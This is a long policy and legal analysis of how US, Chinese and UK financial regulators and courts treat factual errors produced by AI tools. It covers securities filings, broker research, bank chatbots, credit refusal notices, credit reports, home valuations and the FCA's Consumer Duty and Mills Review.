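经济参考报's *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026) describes an error in a Chinese broker's research that may have come from AI. A property report by Founder Securities said that China's State Council had discussed housing policy at a meeting on June 7, 2026. No such meeting took place that day, and the text matched the official account of a meeting on June 7, 2024. People in the industry suspected an AI hallucination, but nobody has confirmed the cause. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, proposed that brokers trace every policy and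 figure to its original source, have people review dates and key data, and keep records of AI edits.

Four months later, China's securities industry association told brokers that analysts must not directly adopt unverified data, views or conclusions from AI, according to 人民财讯's *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* (2026). It also said that some analysts had used false AI-generated content in public. *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* (李, 2026) describes this as the first time the association had written AI review into industry norms. The ban's legal force is uncertain because it appeared in a statistical report alongside recommendations, but it is more explicit than anything in Rule 2241.

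### Lawsuits over AI claims

AI now features in many investor lawsuits. Cooley (2026) counts seven AI-related securities filings in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Randall (2026), in *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*, reports that securities class actions of all kinds rose by 30% in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a large majority of the 51 AI-related class actions filed over five years alleged that companies had overstated or misrepresented what their AI could do.

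Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) also counts cases about "AI algorithm failures". An algorithm can fail without stating a false fact, so these cases may be less like the backlog error than they sound. Zillow, for example, closed its home-buying business in 2021 after its algorithm predicted house prices poorly, and investors sued over what executives had said about the business.

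The SEC's two best-known company cases are also about AI washing. Presto Automation sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors about who owned the technology and how much human help it needed. AI CERTs, a certification company, says 70% of tasks required people. Presto settled without a penalty.

Nate, a private company, ran a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $42 million while overseas workers completed the purchases by hand. Nisli (2026) notes that the SEC relied on section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5 and needed no new legal theory. The law firm Quinn Emanuel likewise places the case in a long line of technology frauds.

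As in the cases against Delphia and Global Predictions, people made the false claims in these cases, so they settle little about figures that a model invents. The Presto case is slightly more useful because the SEC relied on section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence, and also faulted the company's disclosure controls. The SEC could bring the same charges over the backlog figure if the company that reported it had sold shares in the meantime.

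More recent disputes go beyond whether the AI works. In August 2026, a New York judge let investors pursue part of a case against CVS Health, which they accuse of hiding how much of its profit depended on AI. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that the surviving claims concern "actionable half-truths".

### Has an AI tool caused a misstatement?

No public SEC order, court judgment or corrected filing from 2025 or 2026 appears to blame an AI tool for a false figure in a company's report. Such errors may still have happened, since a company that corrects a figure usually doesn't have to say what software produced the wrong one. Companies also amend their reports for more ordinary reasons. The National Law Review, for example, describes annual reports filed without audited financial statements or the auditor's consent.

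Outsiders also cannot identify an AI error from the mistake alone. In *A股信披放大镜｜9月已有14家公司出现低级错误*, the Chinese journalist 胥 (2026) found obvious errors in 68 of more than 60,000 company announcements in August 2026, or about one in 900. Errors in early September included the date "June 31". A careless person could have made any of these errors, and a search for obvious slips would miss a plausible false number like $840 million.

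Firms that help companies prepare or check their filings have let AI errors into other documents. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about their organizations (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, attributed the errors to hallucination. *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* (Umesh, 2026) describes fabricated citations in PwC publications, and Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) covers false citations in a court motion by Sullivan & Cromwell. None of these documents was an audit or a securities filing, which usually go through more review, but they show that expensive advisers don't always catch invented facts.

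The SEC may not be the first to bring a case. Haynes Boone reports that 52 of the SEC's 56 actions against public companies in fiscal 2025 came in the first quarter, under the previous administration. The firm warns that a new administration in 2029 could still bring cases over some of today's errors.

### Should scienter change for AI?

Some scholars worry that companies will escape liability by delegating work to software. Mihailis Diamantis argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions and favour judging them by objective standards such as reasonable care. The shareholder law firm Robbins LLP warns of "accountability gaps" when software causes harm that nobody intended.

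In 2018, Yavar Bathaee proposed that courts keep the usual intent tests when people supervise an AI system or can understand how it works, and relax them when the system operates autonomously or its workings are opaque. Bathaee rejected strict liability because it could discourage innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

The opposing worry is that honest mistakes will be treated as fraud. In *Hochfelder*, the Supreme Court refused to extend private Rule 10b-5 claims to negligence, partly because Congress had attached limits to the provisions that don't require intent, such as section 11. If investors could use Rule 10b-5 for careless errors, they could avoid those limits. If an AI tool swapped two digits, a company might then face claims from everyone who bought its shares on the market, not just the buyers in one offering.

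Diamantis's approach seems too broad for ordinary filings. The manufacturer's sales database contained the correct figure of $480 million, and under this approach the company would count as knowing the truth about almost any such clerical error. Bathaee's compromise is better suited to automated trading than to quarterly reports, which officers must certify and therefore should supervise.

Investors who bought existing shares on the market after an honest but careless error have the weakest protection. They can't sue under section 11 or section 17(a), and Rule 10b-5 requires scienter. The same gap exists when an employee types the wrong number, but AI could widen it by producing more text that nobody has read.

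Courts could narrow the gap without redefining scienter by treating it as severely reckless for a company to publish unchecked figures from a tool it knows to be unreliable. The evidence would have to show that the company knew that particular tool was unreliable for that kind of figure. Every company knows that language models sometimes make mistakes, and if this general knowledge were enough, any material AI error could count as fraud.

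## Errors by US banks, lenders and credit bureaus

US consumer finance law has no general rule that a firm's AI tools must be accurate. Separate rules cover what a bank tells its customers, how it handles their disputes, why a lender refuses credit, what a credit report contains and how a lender values a home. These rules differ in their standards and in who can enforce them. Enforcement is now the bigger question because the CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance and brings very few cases.

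### Wrong fees and the deception test

Suppose a bank's AI assistant tells a customer that a checking account has no monthly fee, when it costs $12 a month unless the customer keeps at least $1,500 in it. The customer opens the account, keeps $400 in it and pays $144 in fees in the first year.

The assistant's answer is very probably deceptive under the UDAAP ban in the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010. "No monthly charge" has only one reasonable interpretation, and a false statement about price is almost always material. A correct fee schedule elsewhere on the bank's website is a weak defence, because someone who asks a direct question can reasonably rely on the answer.

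The bank's state of mind affects the size of the penalty, not whether there was a violation. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum daily penalty is $5,000 for an ordinary violation, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one. A bank that ignored complaints about its assistant would therefore risk a much larger penalty than one that had no warning.

The CFPB has said it repeatedly found that giving customers inaccurate information can violate the ban, including when customer service staff gave the information. The same standard presumably applies when a bank replaces those staff with software.

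The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (June 2023) found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and cited an estimate that 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. It warned that wrong answers from a chatbot may break the law where the law requires accurate information.

The study had little evidence on wrong answers, and what it had came from tests of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Most of the complaints it quoted were about circular conversations or the lack of a human to talk to. The bureau did not estimate how often banks' own chatbots were wrong. A footnote states that the study is "not intended to impose any obligations" and does not interpret any law. Banks must still follow the statutes it mentions.

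The study also cited an estimate that a chatbot saves a company about $0.70 per conversation. At that rate, a million conversations would save the bank in the example $700,000. If the false answer led a customer to open the account in 1% of those conversations, and each of these customers paid $144, they would lose $1.44 million in total.

### Hello Digit's no-overdraft promise

The bureau's best-known case about a faulty consumer algorithm involved Hello Digit, a savings app that charged $5 a month. Its algorithm analyzed each customer's checking account, calculated how much the customer could spare and moved the money into savings. The company promised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and guaranteed no overdrafts. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022), the company also claimed to save the "perfect amount".

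Hello Digit's algorithm routinely overdrew customers' accounts, and their banks charged them fees. The CFPB said that the company received complaints about overdrafts every day and nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement from 2017 onwards, many of which it refused despite having promised to pay. The company also kept interest that it had said it would not keep.

CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* summarises the August 2022 order, which required the company to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers whose claims it had refused. The penalty was about forty times the minimum repayment, but it also covered the promise about interest.

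Hello Digit's algorithm poorly predicted what customers could afford, but the false statements were the company's promises, which people wrote. In the checking account example, software generates the false promise, but the same deception test applies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban on deception against most companies that aren't banks. In 2022 it accused Credit Karma, which shows consumers offers for financial products, of falsely telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards. For many offers, card issuers turned down almost a third of applicants. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million. An AI assistant that tells a customer "you qualify for this card" without checking the issuer's criteria would make much the same false claim.

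### Disputes that a chatbot misses

Customers also use chat to report errors, and a bank that misses a report can break the law without saying anything false. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, sets deadlines that run from the customer's notice. The customer must identify the account and explain why they think there is an error, but needs no special wording.

Suppose a logged-in customer types "I never sent that $900 transfer" to a bank's chatbot on Monday, June 1. The bank normally has ten business days, until June 15, to investigate and decide. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the $900 while it investigates. If the chatbot replies with a list of recent transactions and does not alert staff, the deadline can pass before any employee knows about the dispute. A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address,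 but only if it has reasonable procedures for redirecting those who try another way.

The CFPB warned in its study that some chatbots recognise a dispute only when the customer uses particular words. It quoted a customer whose bank twice promised in chat to open a dispute and then didn't. The complaint doesn't make clear whether the chat agents were people or software. Language models probably handle unusual wording better than the keyword systems common in 2023, but a model with no connection to the bank's dispute system could write "I have opened a dispute for you", and the customer would stop trying to open one.

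Regulation Z has a separate procedure for credit cards. The customer must send written notice to the address the card issuer has given for disputes, within 60 days of the statement that shows the error. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days.

Apple and Goldman Sachs had problems with this procedure on the credit card they launched in 2019. The trade news site Banking Dive reports that, according to the CFPB, Apple failed to pass thousands of customers' disputes to Goldman, and Goldman failed to properly investigate many of those it received. Some customers had inaccurate negative entries on their credit reports as a result. Apple paid a $25 million penalty, and the CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers. Apple strongly disagreed with the bureau's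 account. No language model was involved, but a bank could make the same mistake if it used a chatbot that collected disputes without reliably passing them to the staff who investigate them.

### Wrong reasons for refusing credit

A lender that refuses an application must usually tell the applicant within 30 days. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Telling the applicant "You did not reach our minimum score" isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered.

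Even when a lender uses a simple scoring model, a refusal can have more than one accurate explanation. Suppose the model subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of income spent on debt payments and adds 3 points for each year of credit history. The lender refuses someone who spends 45% of their income on debt payments and has two years of credit history. The commentary lets the lender find the main reason by comparing this applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants.

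| Comparison group | Average spent on debt | Average credit history | Points lost to debt | Points lost to short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | 30% | 5 years | 30 | 9 |
| All applicants | 38% | 9 years | 14 | 21 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method, and short credit history is the main reason under the second. Either reason would be acceptable, but "insufficient time in your job" would be false because the credit model did not use employment data. A lender could introduce that error by asking a language model to write the refusal letter, since such letters often mention employment.

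Machine-learning models make it harder to explain why a lender refused credit, because the factors they use interact. Lenders often use a second program to estimate how much each factor contributed, and that estimate can be wrong even when the refusal was sound.

Regulation B excuses a mechanical, electronic or clerical error in these notices if the lender can show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it. The lender must also correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error. This defence might protect a lender that compared each notice with the model's actual inputs, but probably not one that sent notices unchecked.

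The case against the student lender Earnest shows how a lender can give applicants the wrong reasons for a refusal without using a language model. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the state's allegations, which Earnest denied. Employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, but the menu left out some factors that the scoring models used, such as the applicant's type of degree. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. It sometimes produced none, and the application then went to an employee who couldn't see why the scoring model had refused it.

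Earnest agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 million and change its procedures. It must use interpretable models for credit decisions and be able to validate "each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice". For a language model that writes refusal letters, that is a much stricter requirement than checking a sample. Earnest must also keep a record of each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction. Much of the case concerned discrimination, so the payment is a poor guide to what a wrong reason would cost a lender. The terms also bind only Earnest.

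### Credit reports and "maximum possible accuracy"

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". A bureau that reports a false entry does not violate this requirement if its procedures were reasonable. Courts judge reasonableness by weighing the burden of a further check against the harm it would prevent.

Even a small error rate at a national credit bureau can affect many people. A tool that put records in the right file for 99.9% of 200 million people would leave 200,000 with someone else's records or without some of their own. In a 2012 study of 1,001 consumers, the FTC found that about 5% moved into a better credit-risk tier after errors in their credit reports were corrected.

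*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is the leading example of careless matching by software. TransUnion sold an alert that told businesses when a customer's name matched a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The software compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of a false match, and a jury awarded more than $60 million to him and 8,184 others. The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them could sue over accuracy, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business. That limit would also affect claims over AI errors. Even if a bureau was careless, a person may be unable to sue for damages in federal court over a false entry that stays in its files.

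Regulators can act before an injured consumer sues. In 2018 RealPage, which screens tenants for landlords, paid $3 million to settle FTC allegations that its software matched applicants to other people's criminal records because its criteria were too loose. Two years later AppFolio, another tenant-screening company, agreed to pay $4.25 million after the FTC accused it of relying on a supplier's records without reasonable checks. A credit bureau that buys an AI tool to read court records should expect similar scrutiny of its own checks.

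In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for mishandling disputes and for flawed code that had produced inaccurate credit scores. The scoring problem was close to a pure software error, but the penalty covered both problems, so it is unclear how much of it was for the code.

When a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and the lender that supplied the information must investigate too. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a bank that had checked a disputed debt against little more than its own computer record. AI tools could repeat that mistake quickly. If one tool misread a loan file and reported two missed payments, a second tool that checked only the resulting record would confirm the error.

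### Misvalued homes

An automated valuation model estimates a home's price from data such as its size, location and recent sales nearby. The estimate is a prediction, so it can be wrong without there being a factual error. But if the model uses 2,300 square feet as the size of a 2,000-square-foot house, that is a factual error. At $200 a square foot, it would value the house at $460,000 instead of $400,000. A lender that lends 80% of the estimated value would then lend $368,000, which is 92% of what the house is worth.

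Six federal agencies, including the CFPB, adopted a quality control rule for models that estimate home values in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. It covers lenders that use a model to value a borrower's main home when deciding on a mortgage, and issuers of mortgage-backed securities. They must have policies and controls designed to ensure "a high level of confidence in the estimates". The controls must also protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, provide for random sample testing and comply with anti-discrimination law.

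The agencies did not set a maximum error, so a lender has to decide what "high confidence" means and how to test for it. It could compare a random sample of estimates with later sale prices. The average difference isn't enough, because a model that overvalued half the homes by 15% and undervalued the rest by 15% would have an average error of zero.

A random sample would probably miss the house with the wrong floor area. Regulation B provides another check by requiring mortgage lenders to give applicants a copy of written valuations, including automated ones, for loans secured by a first claim on the home. The borrower may notice that the valuation overstates the floor area by 300 square feet. The quality control rule, however, doesn't cover a licensed appraiser's use of a model in preparing an appraisal.

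### What the CFPB withdrew

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). Several dealt with algorithms or with errors that AI tools could make. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) lists all 67.

| Withdrawn document | Subject | Law that still applies |
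|---|---|---|
| Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Reasons for refusing credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B |
| Circular 2022-07 | Investigating disputed credit report entries | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Advisory opinion on name-only matching (2021) | Matching records to the right person | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Circular 2024-06 | Background reports and algorithmic scores for workers | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
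| Circular 2024-01 | Comparison sites that steer consumers | UDAAP ban |

The first two circulars had said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complicated algorithm, and that choosing the closest reason on a sample form wasn't enough if it was inaccurate. Lenders no longer have that plain explanation of the rule, but the rule still requires specific and accurate reasons.

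The CFPB's chatbot study is not on the list of withdrawn documents. The bureau has archived its announcement of the study, with a warning that the information may be outdated. Archiving the announcement has little legal effect because the bureau never presented the study as binding.

The bureau has since changed Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three main changes, which took effect on July 21. The most controversial removed liability for disparate impact, meaning policies that are neutral on paper but disadvantage a protected group. The others narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders. The requirement to explain refusals was not among the changes.

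The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group have challenged the amendments in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Both suits concern biased decisions rather than false explanations, so a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't by itself restore the circulars on refusal reasons.

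### What the bureau enforces now

In its 2025 notice, the CFPB said it was limiting enforcement to areas where a statute required it. An April 2025 memo by its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, made mortgages the top priority and listed errors in the data that lenders supply to credit bureaus. A payment wrongly reported as missed therefore fit the CFPB's stated priorities better than a chatbot's mistake about a $12 fee. Paoletta became acting director in August 2026, according to *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (Berry, 2026).

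On fair lending, the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The FTC has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Neither change makes it lawful to give an applicant a false reason for a credit decision.

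The bureau has also dismissed or withdrawn 57% of its enforcement cases, according to the GAO audit. Banking Dive reports that it ended Apple's order more than four years early and also ended an order against U.S. Bank, which the bureau had accused of withholding provisional credits from some customers who reported unauthorised transfers. In November 2025 it ended a 2023 order against a national credit bureau over security freezes, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Terminates 2023 Consent Order Against a National Consumer Reporting Agency* (2025).

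GAO describes a 2026 plan for further cuts that would eliminate 67% of the bureau's workforce, or 1,152 full-time positions. In July, under an agreement between the bureau and its staff union, a federal judge put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry (2026), in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

Outsiders also have less information about errors. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the bureau will stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, which the chatbot study relied on heavily. Without these accounts, a researcher could count complaints about a bank but would struggle to tell whether its chatbot had misquoted a fee.

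### States as a substitute

Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the Earnest settlement as an example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks. Massachusetts didn't need an AI statute to reach the settlement. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) notes that the office had advised companies in April 2024 that existing consumer protection law covers AI. The office then treated violations of the federal credit law as violations of the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

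PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the state's regulators want to know who pays when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts. This mainly concerns conflicts of interest, but a payment could explain why an assistant mentions a card's rewards and omits its annual fee. Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules on chatbots and on AI used in important decisions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks, technology companies and other businesses object to the short timetable and to possible conflicts with existing laws. Some states have also sued AI developers.

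States cannot fully replace the CFPB at the largest banks. Their attorneys general can enforce the federal UDAAP ban against many firms, but not directly against national banks such as Bank of America and Wells Fargo. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court let states sue national banks under state laws that federal law doesn't override, but it did not let them inspect those banks as a supervisor would. A state that suspects a national bank's AI assistant is misquoting fees may therefore have to sue before it can force the bank to hand over transcripts.

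Private lawsuits fill part of the gap, because federal statutes let consumers sue over missed disputes, wrong reasons for refusing credit and many credit report errors. Consumers cannot sue under the federal UDAAP ban, so the chatbot's false answer about the checking account is among the errors that depend most on a government agency to act.

### The dispute over the federal retreat

In its notice withdrawing the guidance, the bureau argues that an agency should create obligations through rules, after public comment, or through individual cases. It says that some of the guidance went beyond the statutes, and that even the lawful parts could add to firms' costs. It also argues that other federal agencies and the states already regulate much of the same activity. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) similarly defends the Regulation B amendments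 as a return to the text of the statute.

The procedural argument has some force, because firms often feel they must follow guidance that no court has reviewed. It is less convincing for the circulars on refusal reasons, which largely repeated what Regulation B and its commentary already required. Less guidance also does not always make compliance easier. Two lawyers, Kolodziej and Chastain (2025), titled their article *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty*.

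The bureau's reliance on states is harder to defend. GAO found that the bureau planned to do less where states "have and exercise ample authority", but had not defined the phrase or identified the institutions this would affect. The bureau had also stopped taking part in multistate examinations and withdrawn from joint enforcement with states. The same notice that pointed to the states' powers withdrew a 2022 document on their authority to enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Act and another that gave them wide scope to pass their own credit reporting laws. In October 2025 the bureau replaced the second document with one that interpreted that scope much more narrowly.

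The loss of examinations probably matters more for AI errors than the loss of guidance. A customer who pays an unexpected $12 charge may never connect it with a chatbot's answer from three months earlier, but an examiner with access to the transcripts could find every customer who received the same answer. Firms still have reason to keep those answers accurate, because a future director could act on errors they are making now. The bureau generally has three years after discovering a UDAAP violation to sue, and claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can go back five years.

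## The United Kingdom's approach

The FCA has no rules specific to AI and doesn't plan to introduce any. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, the FCA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in late 2025 that its approach was technology-neutral, principles-based and focused on outcomes. When an AI tool makes a factual error, the FCA can use its rule against misleading communications, the Consumer Duty, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people answerable for parts of a firm. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* adds the rules on risk controls, outsourcing, operational resilience and complaints to this list.

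Suppose a UK investment platform's AI assistant quotes a 0.05% fee for a fund that charges 0.50%, and a customer invests £100,000 in the fund.

### Clear, fair and not misleading

UK investment firms must ensure that their communications with clients are fair, clear and not misleading. Similar rules cover bank accounts, insurance and consumer credit. The false fee is misleading under these rules because a customer comparing funds would be using a number that is wrong by a factor of ten.

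The rule doesn't mention intent or negligence. If a firm took reasonable steps to comply, the FCA's rulebook protects it from private claims for damages over a breach, which implies that a careful firm can still breach the rule. The rule applies in proportion to the type of message, so a chat answer needn't contain everything in the fund's prospectus. But this doesn't excuse a firm that gives the wrong number to a customer who asked only for that number.

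Fault has more effect on the fine. The FCA usually starts with a percentage of the firm's revenue from the relevant part of its business, from 0% to 20% depending on how serious the breach was. Reckless or deliberate breaches tend to fall near the top of that range. If the platform earned £10 million from that part of its business, the starting figure would be £500,000 at 5% and £2 million at 20%, before adjustments and a 30% discount for settling early.

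In 2021 the FCA fined the home insurance businesses of Lloyds Banking Group £90.7 million over renewal letters. Between 2009 and 2017 the businesses sent nearly nine million communications that described the renewal price as competitive, without checking that it was. They also promised about half a million customers a discount that they never applied. The false discount resembles the false fee, although no language model was involved, because in both cases an automated process tells many customers something about a price that the firm's own records contradict.

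### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023 for products on sale at the time. Under the Duty, firms must work actively towards good outcomes for retail customers, deal with them in good faith and avoid causing them foreseeable harm (Faegre Drinker, 2025). More detailed rules require firms to support customers' understanding and monitor their outcomes. The FCA judges firms against what a prudent firm would have done with the information available at the time, so an error that nobody could reasonably have expected might not breach the Duty.

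A firm's own tests are a better guide to which errors are foreseeable than the industry's general knowledge that language models sometimes invent facts, which makes every hallucination foreseeable in a loose sense. Suppose the platform asks its assistant 1,000 questions about fees before launch and gets 20 wrong answers. If it launches anyway, it can expect roughly one in 50 customers who ask about a fee to get a false figure. If it instead connects the assistant to its fee database, repeats the test and finds no errors, the FCA would have a harder time blaming it for a mistake caused by a data failure one night in June. Blaming the platform would be easier if it left the failure unfixed until August.

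The rules on understanding cover problems that a ban on false statements would miss. A bank could have a problem under the Duty if its customers chose worse accounts after it launched an assistant, even if it had told them nothing false. People with only a chatbot chose worse accounts in the FCA's savings experiment. Omissions also matter, because firms must give customers the information they need in time to use it.

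The FCA has also reviewed how firms test ordinary customer communications. Financial Institutions News reports that the better firms used several sources to find out where customers struggled and tested material before and after launch. Weaker firms had little evidence of testing or were unclear about how they used their data. The FCA expects smaller firms to do less, in proportion to their size.

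An overall error rate can hide harm to a particular group. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a month and 1,000 are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If 600 of those errors are among the 10,000 answers given to customers who write in poor English, that group's error rate is 6%, while everyone else's is about 0.4%. The Duty requires firms to consider whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, so the platform should be checking for such differences. If it finds that its actions have caused customers foreseeable harm, it must put things right, which can include compensating people who haven't complained.

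The Duty protects only retail customers, so a pension fund's investment manager who received the same wrong answer would have to rely on the communications rule.

### A named senior manager

The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and reached most other firms that the FCA regulates in December 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. To hold a senior manager liable when the firm breaks a rule, the FCA must show that the manager was responsible for that part of the business and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI* describes senior managers as fully accountable for AI deployments, but this does not make them liable for every wrong answer an AI tool gives.

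If complaints about wrong fees rose from two a month to fifty, and the head of the platform read the monthly report but did nothing, the FCA would have a good case against that person. Its case would be weak against a manager who had ordered tests before launch, seen clean results and switched the assistant off on the day of the first credible complaint.

Relying on a supplier does little to excuse a senior manager when something goes wrong. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its supplier properly, including getting enough assurance about whether the supplier was ready. A manager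 who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figures without testing them on the firm's own funds would be in a similar position.

It can be unclear which manager is responsible for an AI assistant, because the regime has no separate role for AI. A chief operating officer might be responsible for the technology and the head of retail for what customers are told. Each could assume the other was checking the fees. The simplest remedy is to include the assistant in one person's statement of responsibilities before launch.

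### How the result differs from US law

The table compares the likely result of the fund-fee example, and some variations on it, under the two countries' main conduct rules.

| Situation | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A careful firm's assistant gives one wrong fee | No violation by an adviser under section 206(2); possible violation by a broker under FINRA Rule 2210 | Probable breach of the communications rule, but probably not of the Consumer Duty |
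| Tests showed frequent errors and the firm launched anyway | Violation, and possibly fraud | Breach of both, with possible action against the responsible manager |
| Every answer is true, but many customers misunderstand and choose badly | Usually no violation, unless an answer was a misleading half-truth | Possible breach of the Consumer Duty |
| Nobody monitors the assistant, but no customer has yet received a wrong answer | Possible violation of the compliance or supervision rules | Probable breach of the Consumer Duty |

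The UK and US systems differ most in how they treat answers that are true but unhelpful. In the US, an adviser's duty of care covers some of these answers, as does Regulation Best Interest when a broker makes a recommendation. The UK's Consumer Duty also applies without a recommendation, and it covers savings accounts as well as investments.

US and UK rules for individuals also differ. The SEC can punish a supervisor for failing reasonably to supervise another person who commits a violation. In the Two Sigma case, that person was the employee who altered the models. If a language model invents a fee, there may be no such person, because software can't commit a violation and the staff who installed it may have done nothing wrong. UK law instead requires a breach by the firm, so the FCA doesn't need to show that an employee below the manager was at fault. FINRA reduces this difference by requiring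 brokers to assign a principal to each type of business.

US rules are more precise about procedure. They specify which messages need a principal's approval and how many years a broker must keep them, even if those rules fit chatbots badly. The UK's Consumer Duty does not specify how many of an AI assistant's answers a firm should check each week.

### Parliament asks for guidance

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The guidance was to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much assurance senior managers should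 have about the AI tools they are responsible for.

Firms had similar questions. LawFuel reports that they welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI rules, but found it hard to work out how existing rules applied to new situations. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asked for targeted clarification of the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, particularly where firms depend on long supply chains and unregulated technology companies. Some of its members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only problems for which it had evidence.

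Their disagreement is understandable. An example in which a firm checks 300 answers a month would help a small adviser that does not know where to begin. But examiners might treat 300 as too few for a bank with ten million customers and as a minimum for a firm with 200, even though the FCA intended neither.

### The Mills Review

Later in January the FCA asked for views on how AI might change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, as part of a review that its board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to lead. The questions included whether the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime remained fit for purpose, according to Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on July 6, drew on responses from firms and consumer groups, a survey of more than 5,000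 consumers, focus groups and a comparison with other countries.

The Mills Review found the UK's existing rules broadly sound, describing them as a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system" (quoted by HSF Kramer). According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are, though the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to AI that acts autonomously.

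The review made seven recommendations to the FCA's board:

1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need a licence and those that don't.
2. Strengthen coordination and oversight across the financial system.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules to it.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI.
5. Lay the foundations for finance carried out by AI agents.
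6. Use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision.
7. Develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage money.

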